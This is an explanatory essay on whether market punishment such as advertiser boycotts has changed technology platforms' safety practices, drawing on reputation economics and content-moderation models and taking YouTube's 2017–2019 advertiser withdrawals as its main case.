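# Has market punishment ever changed a technology platform's safety practices?

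## What counts as market punishment, and as a lasting safety change?

Market punishment is the loss of trade, revenue, supply or share value that a company suffers after news of its unsafe conduct, without any order from a state. It includes advertisers leaving a social network after a scandal, but not fines. If market punishment works, companies have a reason to behave safely even where no law requires it.

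Whether market punishment has worked on technology platforms depends on what counts as success. A safety practice is a rule, product design, staffing level, test or release decision that a company adopts to prevent harm to users or others. A change in such a practice is lasting if it is still in force two years later and after the pressure has ended. Whether market punishment works is now also a question for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, although they earn money differently from platforms.

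### Who pays a platform, and whom it can harm

A platform is a business that brings together separate groups who want something from one another. Economists call this a two-sided market. Credit cards are a standard example, because shoppers want a card that many shops accept, and shops want to accept a card that many shoppers carry. YouTube connects viewers, video makers and advertisers, and Amazon's marketplace connects buyers with outside sellers. These businesses rely on suppliers. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard carry payments, Apple's and Google's app stores let people install software on their phones, and cloud companies rent out servers.

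Because each group attracts the others, a platform often charges one group little or nothing and earns its money from another. The large social networks get nearly all their revenue from advertisers. Facebook has reported that "substantially all" of its revenue comes from advertising, according to *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025), a study of attempts to change platforms' rules through their advertisers.

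The people who pay are therefore often not the people who are harmed. A teenager harassed by strangers on a social network pays it nothing, while the shampoo maker whose advertisement appears beside the harassment pays but risks only embarrassment. A woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her may never even have opened an account on the site that shows them. She is an outsider, meaning someone the company harms but who does no business with it, and so has none to withdraw. A counterparty is anyone who does business with the company, whether as a customer, advertiser, supplier, employee or investor. Only counterparties can inflict market punishment, so it protects outsiders only as far as some counterparty cares about them or fears being associated with the harm.

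### The channels of punishment

| Channel | What it can withdraw | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Attention, posts, personal data, sometimes a subscription | Their friends and audiences stay behind |
| Advertisers | Spending on advertisements | Other advertisers can buy the space |
| Business customers | Contracts, licence fees, goods they list for sale | Switching to a rival costs time and money |
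| Suppliers | Payment processing, a place in an app store, hosting | They give up fees of their own |
| Investors | Capital and demand for the shares | Other investors buy; a founder may hold the votes |

These channels differ most in how concentrated they are. A single company runs an app store and can, with one decision, cut a platform off from most of its new customers on a type of phone. A large social network, by contrast, has millions of advertisers. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that the top 100 advertisers supplied less than 20% of its revenue, according to Hill.

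Advertisers also want something different from what users need. An advertiser boycott, a public, coordinated pause in buying advertising on a platform, may have a social aim, but advertisers consistently want brand safety, which means keeping their advertisements away from content that could embarrass them. Better brand safety is weak evidence that anyone else is safer, because a platform can achieve it by moving the advertisements and leaving the content where it is. A platform can also remove too much. The advertising industry's shared standard of 2020 listed piracy, spam and obscenity along with terrorism and hate speech, and Hill argues that the industry's way of rating platforms gave them an incentive to take down harmless sexual content. When the blogging platform Tumblr banned adult content to attract advertisers, it disrupted forums that had fostered LGBTQ communities.

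### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of how people respond when an organisation gets worse. It distinguishes exit (leaving or ceasing to buy) from voice (complaining in the hope of repair). Market punishment is mostly exit, or the threat of it. Exit costs a company money, but its managers have to guess why customers are leaving, whereas people who complain say what is wrong. The two can also interfere with each other. In one of Hirschman's examples, a publicly funded school declines, and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school then loses the people who could have pointed out what had gone wrong, and it has no financial incentive to find out.

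Twitter users responded with both voice and exit after Elon Musk bought the platform in October 2022. They criticized his changes on Twitter itself, and some then moved to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. *Eventful migration* (Tkacz et al., 2025) places "critical voice" before migration. Many people closed their accounts right after the takeover, according to The Loop's *Musk’s Twitter takeover has damaged its popularity, but it may yet survive*, but leaving entirely was not a viable option for everyone. A researcher told the Social Science Research Council that many journalists announced a move to Mastodon, but most kept a presence on both platforms or came back when work required it. Announcing a departure is a form of voice, so measuring the exit that accompanies it requires figures on actual use.

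Shareholders face the same choice, since they can sell or vote. In *Exit vs. Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare the two in a model of polluting firms and find that exit is less effective. If a tenth of investors sell their shares in dirty firms, or a tenth of consumers boycott them, fewer than a tenth of firms become clean, because the lower price draws in buyers who do not mind the pollution. Voting works better in the model because an investor with a small stake in many firms loses almost nothing when one of them pays to clean up, so she votes for the cleanup if she gives the public good any weight at all. But voting is useless against a controlling shareholder, a founder or group with enough votes to overrule all other shareholders. Their example is Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook.

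### Five tests

It is easy to tell a story in which a scandal breaks, customers leave and the company reforms. Anyone who claims that market punishment made a platform safer has to answer five questions about the case:

1. Loss: was there a measurable loss, or a credible threat of one?
2. Change: did a specific safety practice change?
3. Cause: do timing and documents point to the loss as the cause, and not to a law, a court, a regulator or press coverage alone?
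4. Duration: did the change last?
5. Harm: did harm fall?

A threat can be enough to meet the loss test, because a company may give way before it loses any money. Campaigners often count on this. In the 1980s the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, led a boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna over the killing of dolphins. According to *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), the group's director did not claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's revenue; the plan was to attach an ugly image to a wholesome brand. But the threat must be credible, meaning that the counterparty could carry it out and had some reason to.

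The change test must apply the word "specific" strictly, because boycotted companies tend to respond with talk. McDonnell and King examined 221 boycotts that activists announced between 1990 and 2005 and found that the target companies significantly increased their "prosocial claims", public statements about their own good works. The increase was larger when the boycott drew more press coverage. Such statements repair a company's image without conceding anything to its critics.

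*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes two boycotts that show the difference between a change and a promise. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which was a change. It also announced that it would raise its spending with minority businesses by 35%, which was a promise that somebody would have to check later. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes the group found offensive. Burger King bought newspaper advertisements defending its support of "traditional American values on television", which were neither a change nor a promise.

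The reason for a duration test is that public attention moves on. King suggested in an article from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that, with so many boycotts competing for notice, companies might do better to "wait it out" than to respond. A company can also make a concession and withdraw it once its critics have turned elsewhere. Hill notes that X (formerly Twitter) and Meta, Facebook's parent company, have both made their definitions of hateful conduct more permissive. Two years is a somewhat arbitrary threshold, but it is long enough for advertising budgets to come up for renewal and for the news to change. A practice that lapses as soon as the pressure lifts fails the duration test, but the lapse is itself some evidence that the pressure had held the practice in place.

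Harm is often the hardest of the five to measure, because the platforms own most of the data. Counts of removed posts are a poor substitute, because a rise can mean either better enforcement or more bad material. Harm can also move from one platform to another. Hill describes far-right creators leaving the mainstream platforms for Gab, a smaller network that markets itself in opposition to those platforms' moderation. Their departure may have made the users who stayed safer, but not necessarily the people those creators targeted.

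### Why cause is so hard to establish

The question about cause is the hardest of the five to answer, even with good data, because scandals usually bring several kinds of pressure at once. Within weeks of a newspaper investigation, legislators may summon executives, a regulator may open an inquiry, users may sue, advertisers may pause their spending and employees may protest. If the company changes a rule two months later, any of these could be the reason. The advertiser boycott of Facebook in July 2020 coincided with mass protests over the murder of George Floyd, a critical audit of the company's civil rights record and a presidential election campaign. Hill concludes only that the boycott "added to public criticisms" that motivated changes.

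The pressures also affect one another. King separates market disruption, which he measures by the fall in a target's share price, from "mediated disruption", the damage that press coverage does to its image. In his data, each further round of coverage deepened the fall in the share price, while an initial fall had only a marginal effect on later coverage. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports an average drop of 0.5% after the announcement of a boycott, and 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott endured. Some of what looks like market punishment is thus an effect of press coverage. Some is also an effect of law, as when an investor sells because she expects the state to impose a large fine.

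For share prices, researchers have a partial remedy in the event study, a method that estimates the effect of news on a share price by comparing the actual return with the return expected that day. King's version first uses 239 days of past prices to work out how a company's shares normally move with the market. The effect of the news is then

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

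where β is how strongly the share tends to follow the market and α is its usual drift. Suppose that β is 1.2 and α is close to zero. If the market falls 1% on the day of the news and the share falls 3%, the share was due to lose 1.2% anyway, and the abnormal return is −1.8%. King added up these figures over two days, and he dropped any case in which other important company news, such as an earnings report, a lawsuit or a change of executives, fell within the same two days.

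The remedy does not work for safety practices. Investors react within days, so a two-day window can catch their reaction before much else happens. A company takes months to rewrite a rule or hire moderators, and during that time courts, regulators and newspapers also put pressure on it. King's rule for dropping contaminated cases would also remove many of the best-known platform scandals, because they involved lawsuits and resignations.

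The best evidence that lost business caused a safety change is an internal record in which managers give it as their reason. Litigation sometimes brings such records out. The next best evidence is that a named counterparty set a condition and a deadline, and the company met the condition by that date. When neither exists, comparison can help. If rivals under the same laws made the same change without losing any customers, the loss probably mattered little. If a company changed its practice only in countries that had passed a new law, the law is the more likely cause. Public statements by executives deserve less weight, because a company that admits a boycott worked invites another and so has a motive to deny it.

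### The bias in famous cases

The cases that people remember are not typical. King's sample of 133 boycotts includes only those that at least one of five national newspapers reported, and he accepts that others are missing. In earlier studies, he writes, a quarter or more of prominent boycotts won some concession. The rate among all boycotts is presumably lower, because King's earlier work found that companies were most likely to concede when coverage was heavy. A concession is also a looser standard than a lasting change in a safety practice, and a sample of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 is weak evidence about businesses whose users pay nothing.

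A boycott's fame also depends on its target. Boycotts of companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms drew 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies not on it, according to the Kellogg School. King advised highly regarded companies to concede early, before the coverage built up. A collection of famous cases will therefore contain too many companies with valuable reputations to protect, and probably too many successful boycotts.

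There is also a bias in the other direction, because market pressure can work without causing a scandal for newspapers to report. A card network might privately warn a platform and get what it asked for, or a company might keep its safety staff because its managers remember what happened to a competitor. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this bias.

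## When does economics predict that markets will punish unsafe conduct?

Economists have long treated reputation as a partial substitute for law, because a firm that sells bad goods loses repeat business. In the early 1980s, they formalized this idea in models and showed that reputation works this way only when many conditions hold.

### What a firm has to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market in which no government enforces contracts and managers "place no value on honesty per se". Buyers cannot judge a product's quality until they have used it, so a firm can sell shoddy goods at the price of good ones. It can do so only once. Buyers share what they learn at no cost, all of them know about the cheating by the next period, none of them forgets, and the firm cannot start again in the same industry under a new name.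 The firm therefore compares one period of unusually high profit with the profit on all its later sales, and it stays honest if

profit from one period of cheating ÷ profit from one period of honest trade < (1 + r) ÷ r

where r is the interest rate per period. Profit here means whatever the firm earns beyond what its people and equipment could earn elsewhere. At an interest rate of 10% a year the right-hand side is 11, so cheating pays only if a year of it brings in more than eleven times as much as a year of honest trade.

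Klein and Leffler's main result is that even perfect communication among buyers is not enough to deter cheating, because competition pushes prices down towards cost. A firm that makes no extra profit from honest trade loses nothing when its customers leave, so it profits from any gain it can make by cheating. Buyers who foresee this will pay only for the lowest quality. Good products reach the market only if buyers pay more than those products cost to make, which gives the seller a profit to lose. Money that a firm has sunk into assets with no value elsewhere, such as a heavily advertised brand, can reassure buyers for a similar reason.

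Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the extra payment must be. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the formula:

price = cost of good quality + r × (cost of good quality − cost of minimum quality)

Suppose that a careful product costs $100 to make and the worst legal version costs $60. At an interest rate of 10%, the price must be $104. A firm that cuts quality then makes $44 once, by selling a $60 product for $104. An honest firm makes $4 every period, and those profits, including the current sale, are also worth $44 today.

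The necessary premium rises when buyers are slow to notice a cut in quality. In this example, it rises from $4 to about $13 if they need three periods to notice, and to $16 if they have only a one in four chance of noticing in any period. Shapiro gives a safety feature as his example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase. Most people never learn whether a safety feature works, because they never have an accident that tests it.

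Raising the legal minimum also lowers the necessary premium. If a new law bans the $60 version, so that the cheapest product a firm can sell costs $80 to make, the premium falls to $2 because the firm can save less by cheating. Law can therefore reinforce reputation, since a company that keeps a promise out of concern for its customers' trust may do so partly because a law has made breaking the promise less profitable.

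### A platform weighs a safeguard

The public may never find out that a platform is unsafe, and if it does, only some customers leave. Suppose a platform earns a profit of $10 billion a year and can save $0.5 billion by skipping a safeguard. There is a 10% chance that the public finds out, in which case the platform loses customers who account for 5% of its profit, or $0.5 billion a year. Whether skipping the safeguard is profitable then depends on how long those customers stay away.

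| What the lost customers do | Profit lost if the public finds out | Expected loss, at a 10% chance | Saving from skipping the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All return after a year | $0.5 billion | $50 million | $500 million |
| A fifth of those still away return each year | about $1.7 billion | about $167 million | $500 million |
| None ever return | $5 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

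The figures for longer absences use a discount rate of 10% a year, at which a permanent loss of $0.5 billion a year is equivalent to losing $5 billion today. If the customers all return after a year, the platform saves ten times as much by skipping the safeguard as it expects to lose. Even if exposure were certain, the platform would break even, because losing 5% of its trade for a year costs exactly what it saved. At the assumed probability of exposure, it breaks even only if the customers never return.

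In Klein and Leffler's model, the same platform would risk all its future profits. A profit of $10 billion a year forever is worth $100 billion at this discount rate, two hundred times the saving. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss falls to $10 billion, and if only one customer in twenty then leaves, it falls to $0.5 billion, which equals the saving. The model predicts a strong punishment because it assumes that buyers find out and act together.

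Market power affects market punishment in two opposite ways. A dominant platform makes large profits, so it has more to lose. But its users and advertisers have fewer alternatives, so fewer may leave after a scandal, and more of those who leave may return. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

The size of the harm affects the platform's expected loss only if greater harm makes exposure more likely or drives away more customers. Otherwise, the expected loss is the same whether skipping the safeguard injures ten people or ten thousand.

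### Cheated customers and injured strangers

In 2012, Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington, surveyed the evidence on corporate misconduct. His central finding was that reputational losses are large when a company cheats its counterparties and negligible when it harms outsiders. A reputational loss is the value a company loses, apart from fines and damages, because counterparties offer it worse terms. Researchers usually estimate it by taking the fall in the company's share price and subtracting the parts that have other explanations.

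False accounting is a clear case of cheating counterparties, because investors and lenders rely on the accounts. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) collected all 585 cases in which US federal authorities took action against a firm for misrepresenting its finances between 1978 and 2002. For each case, they added up the firm's abnormal returns on days with news of it, from the first sign of trouble to the final settlement. The 384 firms with enough data lost an average of 38% of their market value.

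The researchers estimated that 24.5% of this loss was a correction, because honest accounts would have kept the share price lower all along. Another 8.8% reflected fines and shareholder settlements, and they attributed the remaining 66.6% to lost reputation. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 from legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation.

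The reputational part is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it absorbs any error in them. The total also understates losses because many firms had left the stock exchange before their cases ended, often after doing badly, and their later losses are not counted. A federal agency took action in every case, which makes it harder to say what investors would have done without one. Still, the largest fall in share prices, 25% on average in a single day, came with the event that first drew the authorities' attention. In more than half of the cases where the researchers could identify that event, it was the firm's own disclosure of irregularities.

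As the theory predicts, reputational losses were larger at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning promises that courts could not easily enforce. In a 1993 study of corporate fraud by Karpoff and John Lott, legal costs made up an even smaller part of the total loss. The affected companies lost an average of $60.8 million in share value, and legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of that, according to the University of Washington.

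These losses fell on firms that got caught. Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied about 40% as many enforcement actions as there were accounting restatements, which suggests a fair chance of detection, but they call this a very rough guide. In an average year, the actions affected only 0.32% of listed firms. A 2014 study by Dyck and colleagues, cited by VoxEU, put the probability that a company engages in fraud in any given year at around 15%. The two figures may not cover the same conduct, but if the 15% estimate is even roughly right, most fraud escapes market punishment because investors never learn of it.

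Pollution is a useful comparison because the people who live downwind of a factory are mostly not its customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little or none of the loss could be attributed to reputation.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova. The researchers measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report of each violation. Reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. In the 148 cases where the researchers could find the penalties, the share-price loss averaged 0.62% of the firm's market value, while fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged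 2.26%. When they left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation appeared to explain about a fifth of the loss, but they could not distinguish this share from zero. The loss rose with the size of the eventual fine or damage award but was unrelated to the type of harm.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study and confirmed the result for the original period. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in the share price and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. The more recent data are more relevant here because they include years when bad news spread online and more investors said they cared about the environment. Neither change seems to have produced a reputational penalty large enough to detect.

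Fraud and pollution differ in more than who is harmed. False accounts can conceal a failing business, and about a third of the firms in the fraud study went bankrupt, whereas a polluting firm may be healthy. This must explain some of the gap between 38% and 1.69%. It matters less when comparing the share of the loss due to reputation, which was two-thirds in the fraud study and too small to measure in the pollution study. With 148 cases, the pollution study could have missed a small reputational effect, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as that found for fraud.

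The finding implies that legal penalties have to be larger where reputational penalties are small. Wehrly, in *CEJS Fellowship Summary*, sets out the standard reasoning that the total penalty a firm expects for an illegal act, legal plus reputational, should equal the harm the act does to society. In the safeguard example, if the customers return after a year, it would take a $4.5 billion fine on exposure to make the platform break even.

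Legal penalties may not fill the gap reliably. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of the variation in environmental penalties, which fits the complaint that these penalties are unpredictable. Brady and colleagues found that average penalties rose over time but shrank relative to the firms' market values.

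Legal and reputational penalties may also be harder to separate than this arithmetic suggests. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that observers judge a wrongdoer's character partly by the penalty it risked. A company that ignores a danger despite the threat of a large fine looks more reckless than one that ignores it when no fine is likely. A strict law could therefore make customers react more harshly too.

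### What advertising and subscriptions reward

These reputation models treat quality as a single thing that every buyer wants more of. On a social network, one user's post can annoy another user, and the platform chooses which of them to please through content moderation, meaning its decisions about which posts to remove. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models how this choice depends on whether the platform earns its revenue from advertising or subscriptions.

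In the model, users are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how extreme their posts are. A user at position x gains αx from posting, so more extreme users gain more. Everyone sees every post, and each user gains v from reading, minus the discomfort she feels at each post more extreme than her own. Milder posts cause her no discomfort. The platform chooses a cutoff and removes all posts more extreme than that, and users whose posts would be removed don't join. A platform funded by advertising earns a fixed amount per user, while one funded by subscriptions sets its fee as well as the cutoff.

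A platform funded by advertising wants as many users as possible, so it removes extreme posts only if doing so attracts more mild users than it drives away extreme ones. In Liu and colleagues' model, this happens when people care enough about reading compared with posting (α < √(2v)). In their illustration, where v = 0.25 and α = 0.2, the mildest 53% of users stay away from an unmoderated platform because they find it too unpleasant. With the best cutoff for removing posts, the platform loses the most extreme 29% of users, but everyone else joins.

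A subscription platform can also profit from its users' enjoyment by charging them more. When it moderates, it is stricter, removing the most extreme 59% in this example. But it is less likely to moderate at all, because the fee tends to drive away mild users and those who remain are less bothered by extreme posts. Liu and colleagues therefore expect subscription platforms to be either the most extreme or the least extreme, citing Gab and LinkedIn as examples.

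They compare both with a hypothetical social planner who maximizes the total well-being of the users:

| Who decides | Cutoff | Cutoff in the example | Share of users excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform funded by advertising | √(2v) | 0.71 | 29% |
| Social planner | ½(α + √(α² + 4v)) | 0.61 | 39% |
| Platform funded by subscriptions | √(2v/3) | 0.41 | 59% |

A platform funded by advertising leaves up some posts that do users more harm than good, because the people who write them count towards its audience. Yet platforms funded by advertising and those funded by subscriptions are both more likely to moderate at all than a social planner trying to maximize welfare. A platform may clean up its content for commercial reasons, without a scandal or threat, so stricter rules that follow a boycott may not be a result of it.

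Liu and colleagues model a platform whose filter misses some extreme posts and removes some mild ones. If the filter is too inaccurate, neither kind of platform uses it. A subscription platform always wants a perfect filter, as the planner does. A platform funded by advertising may prefer a flawed one, even if a perfect one were free, because the flaws allow some extreme users to stay and each of them brings in as much advertising money as any other user. This holds only if users do not mind very much when the platform removes their posts, and only up to a point, since too many extreme posts drive mild users away.

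Better technology does not necessarily make content milder. In this model, once the filter is fairly accurate, further improvement leads both kinds of platform to relax their standards, and the average post becomes more extreme. Executives often blame poor moderation on the limits of their software and promise to improve it. In this model, platforms can partly choose those limits, and an improved filter is weak evidence that users have become safer.

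As a limited check of their predictions, Liu and colleagues paid people to read and grade the written rules of 103 social media platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive rules. Both findings agree with the model, though Liu and colleagues do not call them conclusive, and a platform's written rules may differ from what it enforces.

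In the model, advertisers pay a fixed amount per user whatever appears beside their advertisements, so they never punish the platform. A simple extension gives a rough idea of how large a threat they would need to make. If the advertisers in the example offered 10% less per user unless the platform adopted a stricter cutoff, the platform would give up as much as a tenth of its users to keep the full rate, lowering the cutoff from 0.71 to 0.64. Reaching the planner's 0.61 would take a threatened reduction of about 14%. A threatened reduction of a few per cent would make the cutoff only slightly stricter.

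In a model by Madio and Quinn (2020), as described by Liu and colleagues, a platform moderates solely to attract advertisers who are sensitive to content, and moderation also helps it manage the price of advertising. Some users like the content that these advertisers dislike, and more of it increases users' overall demand for the platform. If this is the more realistic picture, a platform loses part of its audience when it satisfies its advertisers, so it has a reason to let the content return as soon as the advertisers stop watching.

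Which model fits probably depends on the content. Most people dislike seeing threats and gore, as in Liu's model, but a conspiracy theory or a cruel joke may well increase the time they spend on the platform. Both models include only harm to the platform's own business. Even Liu's social planner adds up only the well-being of users, so the planner's cutoff doesn't measure what would be safe for people who don't use the platform.

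### The harms that markets should miss

Taken at face value, the theory predicts that markets will punish a platform more for overstating its audience to advertisers than for failing to remove threats against a stranger. The advertisers did not get what they paid for and have good reason to expect the same next time. The stranger may be in far greater danger, but she does not do business with the platform, and its counterparties have lost nothing.

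In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers leave a dishonest firm to protect themselves. A platform's users and advertisers may object to harm it does to other people. But a user who quits a social network for the sake of strangers bears all the inconvenience of leaving, and her departure alone changes almost nothing. Bad publicity gives an advertiser a selfish reason to leave, but only while the publicity lasts.

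Markets should also fail to punish harms that are slow or hard to trace, even when the victims are the platform's own users. A teenager whose sleep gets worse over several years probably uses several apps, and neither she nor her parents can tell which app is responsible. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell which firm supplied a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, so the firm at fault bears only part of the loss. Similarly, a platform that spends money on protecting teenagers' sleep would share the benefit to its reputation with rivals that spent nothing.

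Reputation also does little to restrain a firm that places little value on future profits. Shapiro calls the extreme case a "fly-by-night" strategy, in which a seller cuts quality, takes the money and leaves the market. A start-up that will run out of cash in six months unless it grows is in a similar position, even if its founders are honest, because profits five years away are worth little to it.

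Even a firm with a long future can lose no more than it is worth. The platform in the example is worth $100 billion, so that is the most its customers and investors can make it lose, whether its carelessness could cause $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion. This limit matters most for catastrophic risks from AI.

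## Did the advertiser withdrawals of 2017 and 2019 change YouTube?

YouTube, Google's video site, lost advertisers in early 2017 over extremist videos, in late 2017 over videos that exploited children, and in February 2019 over predatory comments on videos of children. It changed specific practices each time. The changes in 2017 and early 2018 mainly protected advertisers. The clearest protection for users came in 2019, when YouTube turned off comments on most videos featuring children.

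Brands' advertisements appeared beside such videos because of how YouTube sells advertising. YouTube shares the revenue with video makers, known as creators, through the YouTube Partner Program. In 2012 it removed almost all of the program's entry requirements, as Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh explain in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (2023). YouTube's software decides which advertisement runs with which video, and advertisers and creators have no direct contact, so a company could pay an extremist without knowing it.

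### Extremist videos, early 2017

In February 2017, *The Times* of London reported that brands' advertisements were appearing on websites and YouTube videos that promoted hate speech and extremism. Havas was the first major advertising agency to stop buying from Google, and McDonald's, Vodafone, Audi, Sainsbury's and HSBC also withdrew, according to Bizibl's *March 2017* (2017). *The algorithmic dance* (Kumar, 2019), a study of what became known as the "Adpocalypse", reports that as many as 250 large advertisers threatened to freeze their spending.

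Google's head of operations for Europe, the Middle East and Africa apologized, and the company announced new controls a day later, according to MarTech's *Google announces new brand safety controls for display & video advertisers*. Google's chief business officer described them on 21 March in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (Schindler, 2017). Google would keep advertisements away from potentially objectionable material unless a brand chose otherwise. An advertiser could exclude a channel from all its campaigns at once. Google would also hire more people to check whether content was suitable for advertising, and would soon resolve complaints about misplaced advertisements within hours.

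Google also refunded advertisers for some ads that had already run, which Kumar calls unprecedented in the digital era. It let advertisers exclude five broad categories of video, including "Tragedy and conflict" and "Sensitive social issues".

In April 2017 YouTube stopped running advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. Bardin (2017), a YouTube vice-president, presented this as a defence against people who copied other creators' videos. But the threshold also helped to keep a promise Schindler had made to advertisers a month earlier, that their advertisements would run only with legitimate creators, not with impersonators or rule-breakers.

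### Videos exploiting children, late 2017

YouTube lost advertisers again later in 2017, after their advertisements appeared beside videos of "scantily clad children", according to Axios' *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018* (2017). This time some of its measures directly protected users. Wright (2017), in *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, reported that in one week in November YouTube closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos that might endanger a child, whatever the uploader's intent. Wright also said that YouTube would now turn off all comments on any video of a child that drew predatory comments.

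YouTube removed advertisements from another 500,000 videos that showed family characters in violent or offensive scenes. It had already removed them from 3 million videos since June, so that policy began before the second wave.

In December YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, announced a goal for 2018 of having more than 10,000 people across Google working on content that might break the rules. Her post, *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, included people who already did this work in that total, but Axios reported the goal as a plan to hire at least 10,000 reviewers, mostly for YouTube.

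In January 2018 YouTube raised its payment threshold. A channel now needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past 12 months, and from 20 February the rule also applied to existing channels (YouTube, 2018). The old threshold was 10,000 views over any number of years, which could amount to as little as 83 hours of viewing because YouTube counts a view after 30 seconds.

At the same time, Google (2018) also announced that its staff would check every channel in Google Preferred, the package of popular channels it sold to large brands. Advertisers would be able to choose among three levels of content, and outside firms would report on where the advertisements had run.

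### Predatory comments, 2019

On 20 February 2019, *Wired* reported that people were leaving sexual comments on YouTube videos of children, some of whom looked as young as five. Commenters shared timestamps for moments when a child's body was exposed. AT&T removed all its advertising "until Google can protect our brand from offensive content of any kind", according to Romper's *YouTube Will Disable Comments On Videos Featuring Children Due To Safety Concerns*. Disney, Nestlé and Epic Games also pulled their advertising, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *YouTube updates policy to ban unaccompanied kids from live-streaming*.

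YouTube first removed advertisements from videos of minors that had attracted inappropriate comments, even if the videos themselves were harmless. By 28 February, less than a week later, it had disabled comments on tens of millions of videos that might attract predators, as Newcomb reported in *YouTube Hopes to Silence Child Predators by Shuttering Comments on Videos* (2019). Over the next few months it would extend this to all videos featuring young children and to those of older minors at risk. Only a small number of creators could keep comments open, provided they actively moderated them, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Disables Comments On Tens Of Millions Of Videos Featuring Kids* (2019).

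In June YouTube barred younger children from live streaming unless an adult was clearly with them. It also limited recommendations of tens of millions of videos that showed minors in risky situations, according to YouTube's *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*.

### Protecting advertisers or protecting users

The March 2017 changes were meant to protect advertisers' brands, so an extremist sermon could stay on YouTube without advertisements. Schindler promised a "hard look" at what YouTube allowed on the site, but all the controls he announced concerned advertising.

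The payment thresholds may have helped users indirectly by giving people less reason to upload shocking videos for money. They did not deter propagandists who didn't need the money. They were also based on a channel's size, which is a poor guide to its content. When YouTube raised the threshold in 2018, it acknowledged that a single large channel could still damage the community and how advertisers saw the site.

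The 2018 threshold was also a small concession for YouTube. Small creators bore most of the losses, and the channels that stayed in the programme accounted for more than 95% of YouTube's reach for advertisers.

Closing the comments did YouTube more harm, because comments keep viewers and creators involved with the site. In an April 2019 letter, Wojcicki acknowledged that the closure had hurt many innocent creators and called it a trade-off in favour of protecting children (YouTube, 2019). Advertisers had asked for less, since AT&T's condition was about its brand. But the predators were commenting on ordinary family videos, the kind many brands want to appear beside. Moving the advertisements elsewhere would have meant giving up good advertising space, which may be why the advertisers' interests coincided with the children's.

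### What creators lost

In 2018 YouTube played down the loss to the creators it was about to remove from the programme, reporting that 99% of them had earned less than $100 in the previous year and 90% had earned less than $2.50 in the previous month. According to Abou El-Komboz and colleagues, most of these creators lost their payments because their channels were too small, not because their content was a problem.

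To measure the effect, Abou El-Komboz and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. A channel with 950 subscribers is much like one with 1,050, except that YouTube stopped paying the smaller channel's owner. The researchers studied 484 German channels with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers, excluding those within ten subscribers of the 1,000 cutoff in case their owners had manipulated the count. They also adjusted for differences in viewing time.

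Over the next six months, creators who lost access uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month than they otherwise would have, a large effect given that the average channel in the sample uploaded only 3.2. The two groups had not differed significantly in the six months before the change. Likes as a share of likes and dislikes, the study's measure of quality, fell by 4.8 percentage points, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

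The affected creators also used about 25 fewer distinct keywords a month to describe their videos, compared with an average of 42. The researchers interpret this as a narrower range of subjects, but creators who upload fewer videos usually need fewer keywords. The main analysis also excludes the 46% of creators in the original data who had left YouTube by late 2020, though a statistical correction for this did not change the results.

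The fall in uploads seems large for people who earned so little. It was concentrated among more experienced creators, and Abou El-Komboz and colleagues attribute it partly to lost status. Someone who had made videos for years as a "YouTube partner" might have taken removal from the program as a sign that the company no longer valued them.

The 2017 withdrawals had a smaller average effect on a broader group of creators. *Content demonetisation and creators' participation* (Rasskazova, 2026) used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change over time among affected creators with the change among unaffected ones. After the boycott of early 2017, affected creators uploaded 10% fewer videos per week. Of the whole sample, 3.3% became inactive between March and October, although some would presumably have stopped anyway.

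Creators who stayed in the programme could also lose income. Under the guidelines Kumar examined, videos about war, terrorism or sexual abuse were generally unsuitable for advertising, even if they were news reports that showed nothing graphic, so a war reporter could lose money under a rule meant for extremists.

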